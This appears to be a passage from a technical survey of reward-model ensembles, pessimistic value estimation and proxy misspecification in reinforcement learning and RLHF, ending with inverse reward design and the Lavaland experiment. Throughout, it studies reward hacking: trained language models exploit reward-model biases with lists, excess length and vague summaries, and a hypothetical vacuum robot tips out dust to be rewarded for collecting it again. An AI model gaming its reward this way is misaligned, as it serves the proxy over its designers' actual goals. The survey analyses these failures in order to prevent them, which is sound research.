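A larger T5 model, fine-tuned on the same data, scored the results. With the largest reward models, Reddit summaries chosen by a pretrain ensemble's average score beat the starting model's summaries 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for a fine-tune ensemble and 85.3% for a single model. In reinforcement learning, the larger T5 model's scores eventually fell for many of the single models and fine-tune ensembles, but for pretrain ensembles they fell only with the smallest reward models. On factual consistency, ensembles helped little, and different pretraining made hardly any difference.

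How an ensemble combined its members' rewards mattered less than which reward models it contained. Eisenstein and colleagues compared the mean, the median, the mean minus one standard deviation and the minimum. The differences were generally small, but the mean was the best or close to it, and they found the minimum inferior overall. The minimum and the standard-deviation penalty did slightly better than the other rules only with smaller models on Reddit summaries. Coste and colleagues, by contrast, found that with noisy labels the mean was the only rule that led to overoptimization under best-of-n selection.

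A second evaluation used PaLM 2, which had not been trained on the preference data, as the judge. It also showed a benefit from ensembles, but it revealed more cases in which further reinforcement learning made the responses worse. The first judge had apparently learned some of the same errors as the reward models.

### Exploits that every member rewarded

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for specific ways the language models had drifted from the training data. They compared five language models, each trained on one member of a pretrain ensemble, with a sixth trained on the average of all five members.

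- In the helpfulness data, about 8% of responses contained a list, whether people had preferred or rejected them. After training, lists appeared in roughly half the responses of the sixth model and of three of the others.
- Reddit summaries became twice as long with the ensemble and copied twice as much text from the post. People had preferred slightly longer summaries, but nothing close to this length.
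- Summaries trained for factual consistency became short and left out numbers. A vague summary has fewer statements that can be wrong.

The ensemble drifted in the same direction as its members. This test averaged the reward models' scores. Taking the minimum instead might have limited the use of lists if the other two reward models favoured them less strongly. It would have done little to limit length, which grew substantially with every reward model.

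### How members come to share errors

Part of the shared error comes from the preference data. Suppose that when one summary is 20 characters longer than another, people choose the longer one 55% of the time. In the Bradley–Terry model, this corresponds to a reward difference of 0.2, or 0.01 per character. A reward model that extrapolates linearly gives a summary with 200 extra characters 2 more points, which corresponds to a predicted win rate of 88%. Five models trained on the same comparisons might learn slopes between 0.009 and 0.011, so even the lowest score rises by 1.8. The data contain no summaries long enough to show that people eventually get tired of the length. Collecting more of the same comparisons would bring the five slopes closer together, which would reduce the disagreement but not the error.

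Shared pretraining also contributes to the errors that ensemble members have in common. A typical reward model's score is a weighted sum of the features in its last hidden layer. Models that share a pretrained network start with the same features, and fine-tuning on a limited set of comparisons may not change them much. If one feature responds both to careful answers and to answers that only look careful, every member can confuse the two. Members pretrained separately have different features, which is consistent with their larger disagreement in Eisenstein and colleagues' tests. However, all five members in those tests still learned from the same kind of text and the same raters.

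Eisenstein and colleagues add that ensembles tend to represent uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad examples but underestimate it far from the data. All members can extrapolate the same way there, like the critics with aligned gradients on Hopper.

Reward models from different developers have more varied weaknesses. Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, tested eight open models on pairs of responses, one sound and one with a deliberate flaw, such as a false claim to authority. In one category of false authority, six of the eight gave the sound response the higher score in over 80% of pairs, while the worst did so in only 34%. An ensemble could help in that category. But in one category of broken reasoning, accuracy ranged from 46% to 79% across the eight models, where guessing would give 50%. The results don't show whether the models failed on the same pairs, and Liu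 and colleagues didn't test ensembles. Their method uses known examples to estimate which directions in the last layer's features correspond to an exploit, then removes those directions from the score. It raised accuracy on the targeted categories by 21 points.

### A convergence theorem for the average

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, give a theoretical argument for averaging. They start from the exact solution of the penalized training problem, which a perfect optimizer would reach:

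π(y | x) is proportional to π₀(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β).

An error in the reward therefore affects the policy exponentially, and a smaller β magnifies the effect. Suppose two responses are equally good and equally likely under the starting model, but an ensemble of five overrates one of them. The table shows how many times as likely as the other response the overrated one becomes.

| Combined score and penalty | One model overrates it by 1 | All five overrate it by 1 |
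|---|---|---|
| Mean, β = 0.1 | 7.4 | 22,000 |
| Minimum, β = 0.1 | 1 | 22,000 |
| Mean, β = 1 | 1.2 | 2.7 |
| Minimum, β = 1 | 1 | 2.7 |

When the KL penalty is weak, taking the minimum of the ensemble's scores removes an overestimate made by a single reward model, while taking the mean only reduces it. Only a stronger penalty limits overestimates that all the models share, but it also limits what the language model can learn from correct scores. Shared overestimates may be why Coste and colleagues' ensembles still needed a small KL penalty in policy training.

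The first theorem states that the largest possible gain in reward equals β times the sum of the KL divergences in both directions between the starting and trained models. The second expresses the same gain as a covariance under the starting model, so developers can estimate the gain from that model's responses before any training.

Theorem 3 applies when n reward models are drawn independently from one distribution, all rewards are bounded, and the models' average over that distribution equals the true reward for every response. If a language model trains on the mean of the n scores, its expected true reward approaches that of a model trained on the true reward as n grows. The bound on the gap is proportional to 1/√n, so quadrupling the number of reward models halves it.

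The theorem covers the mean but not the minimum. Its third assumption also excludes errors that the reward models share. If reward models from separate training runs all overrate long answers, the language model approaches the best policy for the wrong reward. Monteiro Paes and colleagues leave systematic bias to future work.

The experiments measured how close training methods come to the theoretical limit on summarization and safety tasks. Best-of-n selection nearly reached the limit at every divergence, while PPO and a related algorithm, GRPO, stayed well below it. None of the experiments in the main text tested an ensemble.

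### Correlated evaluators under search

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, drop the assumption that evaluators err independently. For J evaluators whose errors have variance σ² and average correlation ρ, the error of the mean has variance

σ² · [1/J + ρ · (J − 1)/J].

As J grows, this approaches ρσ². The ensemble is equivalent to J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent evaluators, which can never exceed 1/ρ. In one of their tests, four reward models were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones, which implies a correlation of about 0.56. At that correlation, adding more models could never raise the equivalent number above 1.8.

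Their Theorem 6 limits the damage when a search picks the highest average score among K responses. It assumes that the errors are sub-Gaussian, meaning that large errors are no more likely than under a Gaussian distribution. Let v be the variance of that distribution for the averaged error. After removing any offset that applies equally to all responses to a prompt, the winner's score exceeds its true quality on average by at most

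√(2v · log K).

On average, the selected response falls short of the best available one by at most twice that amount. The limits on the excess below assume 32 responses and errors with a standard deviation of 1.

| Ensemble | Limit on the winner's excess score |
|---|---|
| One evaluator | 2.63 |
| Five, correlation 0.6 | 2.17 |
| Any number, correlation 0.6 | At least 2.04 |
| Five, independent | 1.18 |

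Making the evaluators more independent therefore helps far more than adding evaluators. The theorem gives only upper limits on the winner's shortfall, and in simulations with Gaussian errors the actual shortfall never exceeded 12% of its limit. The theorem applies to the mean and any other fixed weighting of the scores, but not to the minimum, whose weights depend on which evaluator gives the lowest score.

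Afrin and Shihab prove that no calculation from the evaluators' scores alone, whatever rule combines them, can identify an error that all the evaluators share. For example, if two evaluators both give a response 8 points, its true quality may be 8, or it may be 5 with both scores 3 points too high. Detecting a shared error takes outside evidence, such as a checkable answer.

Another reward model is a poor reference for measuring an ensemble's shared error. If its errors are independent of the ensemble's, comparing the two makes the shared error look larger than it is, because every difference between them includes the outside model's error. The estimate of 1.5 effective models has this problem. Two outside measures with unrelated errors would solve it, but they are hard to find. The rankings of two held-out reward models from different families had a correlation of 0.42 on mathematics answers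 and −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

### A test with checkable answers

Afrin and Shihab also tested different rules on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with known answers. A language model with 360 million parameters wrote 32 answers to each problem, and an ensemble of five reward models picked one. The table shows the results on 120 test problems.

| Rule | Share of correct answers picked |
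|---|---|
| Best single reward model | 7.5% |
| Mean | 10.0% |
| Minimum | 10.8% |
| Penalty on disagreement | 10.8% |
| Weights based on the error covariance | 10.8% |

Selecting answers by the minimum solved one more problem than selecting by the mean, and no rule's difference from the mean was statistically reliable. About 37% of the problems had at least one correct answer among the 32, but every rule selected a wrong answer for most of those problems.

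Going from one reward model to an ensemble of five raised the share of correct picks by 2.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8), averaged over the individual models. It also reduced how much the winner's score overstated its quality. Only the covariance-based weights did at least as well as the mean at limiting this overstatement.

The language model solved 3% of the problems per attempt, so this is a weak test of what happens when a capable model searches for errors. Afrin and Shihab say that results for frontier-size models have not been established. GSM8K's correct answers are also the easiest kind of outside evidence to get.

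Theorem 11, which covers any rule fixed in advance, including the minimum, was tested on the same problems. Applying it involves estimating the error variance from pairs of responses and two outside measures, then adding an allowance for the limited sample. With 80 pairs, the median estimate was 0.017 and the allowance was about 0.61, so the resulting limits were no tighter than the known range of the scores. A useful limit would need about 100,000 pairs.

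### Pessimism without an ensemble

Pessimism can also come from the training objective. In *Sail into the Headwind*, Rashidinejad and Tian (2024) studied methods like DPO on fixed preference data. They constructed a case with three responses in which the data cover the best one well but a poor one badly. If the true rewards differ by 1, a rater still picks the worse response 27% of the time, so a single comparison can easily make the poor response look good. They proved that in this case, with at least about 10% probability, DPO and several related methods end up more than 0.15 below the best achievable reward, on a scale from 0 to 1. This holds for DPO no matter how strongly it penalizes departures from the starting model.

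The preference-training method POWER trains a language model against an unfavourable reward function that still roughly fits the data, much as pessimistic offline algorithms do. It has a performance guarantee relative to the best policy that the data cover. Bad luck in the data can also cause the opposite error, making a good response look poor. Pessimism can't correct that error, so the full method gradually changes the labels of untrustworthy comparisons until they stop affecting training. It scored up to 13.0 points higher than DPO on AlpacaEval 2.0 and up to 11.5 points higher on Arena-Hard, two benchmarks of chat quality. On GSM8K, a benchmark of maths problems, it kept or improved the starting model's accuracy, although the preference training didn't use correct answers as a reward. DPO's accuracy sometimes dropped significantly.

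In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) compared ensembles with a single merged network. They trained a reward model with eight parallel sets of layers, called experts, and then averaged the experts' weights. In PPO with a 1.1-billion-parameter model, two of the three merged versions generally reached higher gold scores than four-member ensembles using the mean, minimum or a variance penalty. Their gold scores still declined after peaking, so some overoptimization remained. On one test of helpfulness comparisons, an ordinary single reward model was right 44.6% of the time, which is worse than guessing, while ensembles using the mean, minimum and variance penalty were right 55.0%, 54.8% and 54.6% of the time.

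Fu and Xue's gold model, with 13 billion parameters, was larger than the reward models it was used to check, but it was trained on the same preference data. If all the models had learned a bias from the raters, outputs that exploited it would have raised the gold score too.

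## Value error and a wrong objective: what the cases share and where they differ

An ensemble of reward models may reduce errors in predicting which answers people prefer, but it can't correct the objective when people prefer answers that aren't good. The same distinction between prediction error and a wrong objective applies to every agent that trains on a reward proxy.

### Splitting the gap

Let r be the reward the designer intends and r̃ the proxy the agent trains on. For a policy π, V_r(π) and V_r̃(π) are the discounted sums of each reward that it would really collect, and V̂(π) is the critic's estimate. The gap between the estimate and the intended value is

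V̂(π) − V_r(π) = [V̂(π) − V_r̃(π)] + [V_r̃(π) − V_r(π)]

= value-estimation error + objective misspecification.

The identity always holds, because it only adds and subtracts V_r̃(π). The misspecification equals the expected discounted sum of r̃ − r under the policy. If the proxy reward r̃ exceeds the true reward r by 0.05 at every step and γ is 0.99, the misspecification is 5.

Training searches for policies with a high estimated value V̂, so it favours those for which either the value error or the error in the objective is large. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski et al., 2023) found that, in a wide range of environments, optimizing an imperfect proxy beyond some point often lowers performance on the true objective.

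With an ensemble, critic i's estimate is

V_r(π) + m(π) + b(π) + u_i(π),

where m is the misspecification, and b and u_i are the shared and individual errors from the first section. The minimum leaves m as it was, just as it leaves b. To an ensemble of critics, a wrong objective therefore looks like one more shared error. The difference is in what removes it. Enough data on the relevant actions can shrink b, provided the critics can represent the right values. (*A Tutorial* points out that more data doesn't remove the bias from targets a critic can't represent.) Perfect critics would still leave m.

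*Embedded Agency* (2019) uses Manheim and Garrabrant's related distinction between ways that optimizing a proxy can fail. In regressional Goodhart, the proxy correlates imperfectly with the goal, and Bayesian reasoning can in principle correct for the expected disappointment. In extremal Goodhart, heavy optimization leads to unusual cases where the proxy no longer tracks the goal. This distinction doesn't match the split above exactly, since a critic and a proxy can each fail in both ways.

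### Five critics and one overpaid action

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, mention a vacuum cleaner that ejects collected dust so that it can collect more. Suppose the designer wants clean floors, but the proxy objective rewards collecting dust. The robot chooses among three actions and has five critics, all trained on the proxy.

| Action | Intended value | Value under the proxy | Critics' estimates | Mean | Minimum |
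|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean the hall | 10 | 10 | 9.7, 9.9, 10.0, 10.1, 10.3 | 10 | 9.7 |
| Clean the study | 9 | 9 | 7, 8, 9, 10, 26 | 12 | 7 |
| Tip out dust and collect it again | 0 | 11 | 10.8, 10.9, 11.0, 11.1, 11.2 | 11 | 10.8 |

With the mean, the agent selects the study because one critic greatly overestimates its value. The minimum removes that error, and the agent selects tipping out the dust instead. The estimate for this action is 10.8, but its intended value is 0. The difference consists of a value-estimation error of −0.2 and a misspecification of 11. Although the minimum corrects the overestimation, the outcome is worse than with the mean, with an intended value of 0 instead of 9.

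A heavier penalty wouldn't help. The critics' standard deviation is 0.14 for tipping out dust and 0.20 for cleaning the hall, so subtracting k standard deviations gives 11 − 0.14k and 10 − 0.20k. Tipping out dust, the wrong action, then leads by 1 + 0.06k, which grows with k. This could easily happen in practice, since a robot that repeats a high-reward action collects plenty of data on it, and its critics' estimates converge.

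If the robot had instead learned from a log in which no robot ever tipped out dust, the critics' estimates for that action might have differed, and taking the minimum might have led the robot to avoid it. Similarly, Li and colleagues' agents did well despite training on wrong rewards because their data was biased towards good behaviour.

### Three proxies with different flaws

A variant of the example replaces the critics with three proxies: the dust collected, a camera's rating of the floor and the resident's rating. In this variant, the designer has put them on a common scale, and the robot knows the exact value of every action under each proxy.

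| Action | Intended value | Dust | Camera | Resident | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean the hall | 10 | 10 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 9 |
| Tip out dust once | 0 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 3.7 | 0 |
| Tip out dust four times | 0 | 44 | 0 | 0 | 14.7 | 0 |
| Clean at full suction and ruin the carpet | 2 | 12 | 12 | 13 | 12.3 | 12 |

The mean ranks the trick below cleaning the hall if the robot does it once, but above cleaning the hall if the robot does it four times. The minimum ranks the trick lower however often the robot repeats it, because the camera and the resident don't reward it. But none of the three proxies measures damage to the carpet, so both rules rank full suction above cleaning the hall, and a robot using the minimum chooses full suction.

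The minimum works if at least one proxy doesn't overrate the selected action. In that case,

true value of the selected action ≥ its minimum score ≥ minimum score of the best action.

The loss is then at most the largest amount by which any proxy underrates the best action. In the example without full suction, this limit is 1, because the camera rates the hall at 9 instead of 10.

Adding proxies therefore makes it more likely that at least one gives an exploit a low score, but also that at least one scores the best action far too low. If the resident is out and the rating defaults to zero, the minimum for cleaning the hall is also zero, and the robot has no reason to clean it.

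### What the offline guarantee assumes

In *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, Jin, Yang and Wang (2020) proved a similar guarantee for learning from fixed data, with episodes of H steps and rewards between 0 and 1. Their algorithm, PEVI, solved the grid world with the key and the lava.

PEVI subtracts a penalty Γ_h(s, a) from each value estimate at step h. The penalty must be an uncertainty quantifier, meaning that with probability at least 1 − ξ, it is at least as large as the error in the estimated target for every state, action and step. With that probability,

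V*(x) − V^π̂(x) ≤ 2 · Σ E_π*[Γ_h(s_h, a_h)], summed over h from 1 to H,

where x is the starting state, π̂ is PEVI's policy, π* is the optimal policy and V* is its value. If the penalty is 0.01 at each of the 20 steps on the optimal path, PEVI loses at most 0.4, even if the data say almost nothing about other paths. *False Correlation Reduction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives the same bound with discounting.

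Errors on other paths do not add to the loss because the penalty prevents overestimation there. Jin and colleagues attribute this overestimation to a spurious correlation between the policy and the estimation errors, which is the optimizer's curse in a fixed dataset. Uncertainty about the optimal path remains, and they prove that no algorithm can do better than PEVI on linear problems, apart from factors that depend on the number of features and episode length. If the data cover the optimal path well, the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, where K is the number of recorded episodes.

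An ensemble's spread is an uncertainty quantifier only if the penalty based on it covers the whole estimation error, including the part that all members share.

The theorem also depends on what Jin and colleagues call compliance: the recorded rewards and next states must come from the task the agent is meant to solve. If the rewards come from a proxy, the guarantee holds for the proxy. For the intended reward, with π_r as the best policy under it, the most that follows is

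V_r(π_r) − V_r(π̂) ≤ bound for the proxy + [V_r(π_r) − V_r̃(π_r)] + [V_r̃(π̂) − V_r(π̂)].

The added terms are how much the proxy underestimates the best policy's return and how much it overestimates the learned policy's return. If the proxy is off by up to 0.05 per step in episodes of 100 steps, these terms can total 10, out of a maximum return of 100. More recorded episodes shrink the proxy's bound but do not reduce this maximum of 10.

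### The cases side by side

The table compares what each method estimates and where it applies its pessimism.

| Case | What it estimates | Minimum or penalty over | What corrects errors | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | Value of the given reward | Two critics | New experience | Underestimation builds up |
| Optimistic actor-critic | Value of the given reward | Two critics, with an upper bound for exploration | New experience in uncertain directions | Both critics underrate the same action |
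| REDQ | Value of the given reward | Two of ten critics | New experience, with 20 updates per step | Large subsets make targets too low |
| Layer normalization (BRO) | Value of the given reward | None; it averages two critics | New experience | Errors in the data remain |
| SAC-N and EDAC | Value of the recorded reward | 10 to 500 critics | Nothing during training | Critics extrapolate in the same direction |
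| MSG | Value of the recorded reward | Spread of up to 64 critics, in the actor's objective | Nothing during training | Narrow data or shared layers hide errors |
| MOPO and MOReL | Next state, and the reward in MOPO | Uncertainty of several dynamics models | Nothing during training | With short rollouts, critics' errors remain even if the model is perfect |
| Wrong-reward tests | Value of a deliberately wrong reward | Value functions or rewards that fit the data | Nothing; data coverage limits the harm | Varied data give the wrong reward more influence |
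| Reward model ensembles | People's preferences | Usually three to five reward models | New labels or checkable answers | All members reward the same exploit |

In the experiments with critics and dynamics models, researchers trained and scored agents on the same task reward, so those results are evidence about value-estimation error. Li and colleagues deliberately misspecified the reward, and the data protected their agents rather than better information about it.

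Reward models have both kinds of error. More labels from the same raters can reduce the estimation error but won't change what those raters prefer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes reward hacking as decision-making under model misspecification. A reward model can fit the existing labels well and still be unreliable in the parts of the output space that optimization moves toward.

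Taking the minimum can protect reward proxies as it protects critics only if the proxies disagree where they are wrong and measure the same quantity on the same scale. They must also be corrected against real outcomes. The designer must be able to tune the degree of pessimism against the true objective, and the loss from caution must be tolerable.

### Disagreement where the members are wrong

Critics partly meet this condition. An and colleagues found that their critics disagreed more about random actions than about familiar ones, but on Hopper the critics often extrapolated in the same direction.

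For evaluators such as reward models, Afrin and Shihab calculate how disagreement relates to error. Let each of J evaluators have a shared error with variance C and an independent individual error with variance U. Then

error variance of the mean = C + U/J

expected disagreement = U · (J − 1)/J,

where disagreement is the variance of the scores around their mean. With five evaluators, C = 1 and U = 0.1, the disagreement is only 0.08 and the error variance is 1.02. With C = 0 and U = 1, the disagreement is 0.8 and the error variance is 0.2. The ensemble that disagrees ten times as much has about a fifth of the error variance.

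Afrin and Shihab cite a 2022 study in which Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving found that the estimated uncertainty of reward model ensembles was only weakly related to their error.

A policy can still exploit the minimum of several evaluators when all of them overrate the same bad response, and low correlation between pairs of evaluators doesn't rule this out. Suppose three evaluators each overrate half of the bad responses, and any two of them err independently. The share of bad responses that all three overrate could be anywhere from zero to a quarter. Afrin and Shihab cite Josef Chen (2026), who makes the same point about language models, that pairwise correlations don't determine how often every model fails on the same item.

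Proxies from different sources, such as a camera and a dust meter, are more likely to meet this condition than reward models trained on the same labels. Eisenstein and colleagues found exploits that every reward model in an ensemble rewarded, even when the models were pretrained separately.

### One quantity on one scale

Critics in one ensemble estimate the same discounted sum of rewards in the same units, so their minimum has a clear meaning. Reward proxies may be in different units, such as grams of dust, camera ratings and complaints per week, so the same proxy may always have the lowest score.

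Afrin and Shihab convert each evaluator's score s to (s − μ)/τ, where μ and τ are that evaluator's offset and scale. They set both on data they don't use for search or evaluation. Converting scores to ranks doesn't by itself make them comparable, because equal differences in rank don't necessarily mean equal differences in quality. When they don't, the designer has to fit the scores to a common target, for instance on held-out examples with known quality.

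Calibration is feasible when the proxies are imperfect measures of the same thing. When they measure different things, such as clean floors and an undamaged carpet, the designer must also decide how much of one is worth a unit of the other, and an error in that decision misspecifies the objective.

### Correction by real outcomes

An online agent can correct an overestimated action value by trying the action. But if the reward function gives an action too much reward, trying it confirms the high value. When the vacuum cleaner tips out its dust, it receives 11 points, which reinforces its estimate of 11 for that action.

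Correction then has to come from outside the proxy, for example from a checkable answer or a person who inspects the floor. New labels on the language model's latest outputs can correct a reward model, to the extent that the raters notice the exploit.

Afrin and Shihab extend their limits on selection error to searches that use earlier scores to choose new candidates, but only if the evaluators stay calibrated given everything the search has already found. They don't claim that the limits hold for training in which the policy keeps adapting to the evaluators, where this assumption can fail.

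### Tuning pessimism against the truth

The right level of pessimism varied widely between robots, and researchers usually found it by measuring the return. A designer who has only a proxy for the intended objective can't do this.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the level from an existing setting. They start from a distribution over possible rewards for each response and replace the reward with

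−β · log E[e^(−r/β)],

where β is the weight of the penalty for leaving the starting language model. Suppose a response's reward is equally likely to be 1 or 3. The formula gives 1.95 for β = 10, 1.57 for β = 1 and 1.07 for β = 0.1. It thus moves from the mean towards the minimum as β falls, and for large β it is close to the mean minus the variance divided by 2β. This connects the three rules that Coste and colleagues compared. The designer still has to choose β and needs a distribution that includes the truth. If every possible reward is too high by b, the result is too high by b as well, whatever the value of β.

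Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, instead consider every reward function that has a correlation of ρ with the proxy in the situations a reference policy visits. They train the agent for the worst of them. Let G be the policy's average proxy reward, in standard deviations above the reference policy's average, and let χ² measure how far its behaviour differs from the reference policy's. If the true reward is in the set and the policy stays within situations the reference policy visits, its true improvement is at least

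ρ · G − √(1 − ρ²) · √(χ² − G²).

The result is in standard deviations of the true reward. For G = 1 and χ² = 2, the true reward improves by at least 0.46 if ρ is 0.9. If ρ is 0.4, the lower bound is −0.52, so the true reward may fall.

Liu and colleagues note that an earlier method, ORPO, chose its setting using the true reward, which isn't feasible when that reward is unknown. They instead chose the assumed correlation, ρ, that gave the best worst-case return. It ranged from 0.3 for traffic control to 0.9 for glucose control. But changing ρ also changes the set of possible rewards, and they acknowledge that without knowing the real correlation, they can't tell which worst case is meaningful.

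Their method had better worst-case returns than ORPO across the tasks they tested. In a language-model task, an ensemble of reward models improved the true reward only slightly over the reference policy and had a lower worst-case return than their method. The worst-case comparison favours their method because it optimizes worst-case return. The "true" reward in this task was also a model, with 8 billion parameters, while the proxy had 70 million.

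### The price of caution

*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a small example of how pessimism can reduce expected reward. An agent in a grid can cross a tile with an unknown reward or take a longer way round. Averaged over the possible rewards, crossing is worth 8.0 and going round 5.2. Subtracting two standard deviations lowers the value of crossing to 2.7, so the agent goes round. It gives up 2.8 in expected reward to avoid a tile that may be harmless. Whether this is a good trade depends on how bad the unknown reward could be.

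Pessimism does more harm when every useful path is uncertain. Shared pessimistic targets failed on the ant mazes, probably because penalties added up along the route to the goal. A set of reward proxies with enough possible flaws can have the same effect, by making every departure from familiar behaviour look dangerous.

Liu and colleagues reduce this problem by considering only rewards that are weighted sums of known features. For traffic, these might be speed, acceleration and the distance between cars. This restriction rules out implausible worst cases, and it gave the best results when the worst-case reward used the same features. When they evaluated the policies with features that were not used in training, the restricted version lost some of its advantage, while the unrestricted version's performance barely changed. Narrowing the set of rewards reduces the performance lost to caution,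 but the set may then leave out the true reward.

### Inverse reward design

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the strongest case for applying pessimism to reward proxies. Their method treats the proxy as evidence about the intended reward and takes the minimum over reward functions that could explain why the designer chose it. A designer chooses a proxy with certain training environments in mind, so it provides little evidence about the intended reward in situations that those environments lack.

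The reward of a path is w · φ, where φ lists its features, such as the number of cells of each terrain, and w gives their weights. The designer has true weights w and supplies proxy weights w̃. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the designer is more likely to choose a proxy if it leads to good behaviour in the training environment:

P(w̃ | w) is proportional to e^(β · w · φ̃),

where φ̃ lists the average features of the robot's paths when it optimizes w̃ in training, and β measures how good the designer is at choosing proxies. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible w. The exact calculation would require planning with every possible proxy, so they use approximations. One treats the proxy as if the designer had demonstrated the training behaviour β times.

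Suppose a robot must reach a target, and its training map contains grass and dirt but no lava. The lava weight does not affect its behaviour in training, so the proxy provides no evidence about that weight. Let the weight be −20, 0 or 20 with equal probability. On a new map, a short route costs 4 and crosses one lava cell, while a detour costs 8.

| Route | Lava weight −20 | Lava weight 0 | Lava weight 20 | Mean | Minimum |
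|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the lava | −24 | −4 | 16 | −4 | −24 |
| Detour | −8 | −8 | −8 | −8 | −8 |

A robot that uses the mean of the possible rewards crosses the lava, and one that uses the minimum takes the detour, even though the proxy reward did not cover lava. The possible rewards agree where the designer tested the proxy and differ elsewhere. With trained reward models, this pattern depends on how the networks happen to extrapolate. This method produces the pattern deliberately, so it can meet the condition on disagreement much better.

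### The Lavaland experiment

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in a grid world called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps included 5% lava. They measured the share of runs in which the robot entered a lava cell.

In one version, the robot had a feature for each terrain, including lava. In another, two sensors agreed about every terrain in training, but on the test maps one sensor read lava as the target and the other read it as grass. This resembles a game in which scoring points and winning go together until a player finds a loophole. A robot that optimized the proxy reward went to the lava if it was closer than the target. With inverse reward design, the robot more often went to a target on which both sensors agreed.

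A harder version had no lava feature. Each terrain produced 50 numbers with some random variation. The designer wanted rewards of 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, and fitted a linear proxy to 1,000 examples of these terrains. The robot again entered lava less often with inverse reward design than with literal optimization. The task became much harder for every method when the designer first trained a classifier to recognize the three known terrains and based the proxy on its output. The classifier could mistake lava for the target before the robot began inferring the reward.

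Taking the minimum over sampled rewards separately at each step worked substantially better than taking it over a whole path. The per-step minimum needs only one sample to give each dangerous terrain a low weight, and that sample can differ between terrains, whereas the whole-path minimum needs a single sample that is pessimistic about all of them at once. The per-step minimum is also more conservative, much like SAC-N's separate minimum for each action.

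The robot also needed a reference point for its rewards. For example, one possible reward might give 10 to action A and 2 to action B, while another gives 4 to A and 5 to B. The minimum is 4 for A and 2 for B, so the robot chooses A. If each reward is shifted so that B is worth zero, A is worth 8 under one and −1 under the other. The minimum for A is now −1, so the robot chooses B, although each reward still ranks the two actions as before. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared three reference points and got the best results with the average features from training. They expect the right choice to depend on the situation. They chose both the reference point and the use of a minimum at each step by testing the options in Lavaland, where they knew that lava was bad.

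### Limits of the method

Worst-case planning avoids anything unfamiliar, so the robot would also avoid what Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call "a giant pot of gold". They expect follow-up questions to the designer to be key to solving this. In Lavaland, caution usually only made the robot take a longer route.

The possible rewards must also include a good approximation of the true one. If the designer described each terrain by its red, green and blue colour values, probably no weighted sum of the three would represent the intended reward well. Inference also requires solving a planning problem, which is much harder in complex environments than in a small grid.

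A more basic limit is the assumption that the proxy works well in training, which the follow-up *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) keeps. The assumption holds for a designer who forgot about lava, but not for one whose robot already exploits the proxy during training. If the vacuum cleaner tips out its dust in the training environment and nobody notices, the method treats this as intended. The possible rewards then tend to be high for tipping out dust, so taking their minimum gives little protection. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a simple model of the designer's mistakes and left systematic errors to future work.
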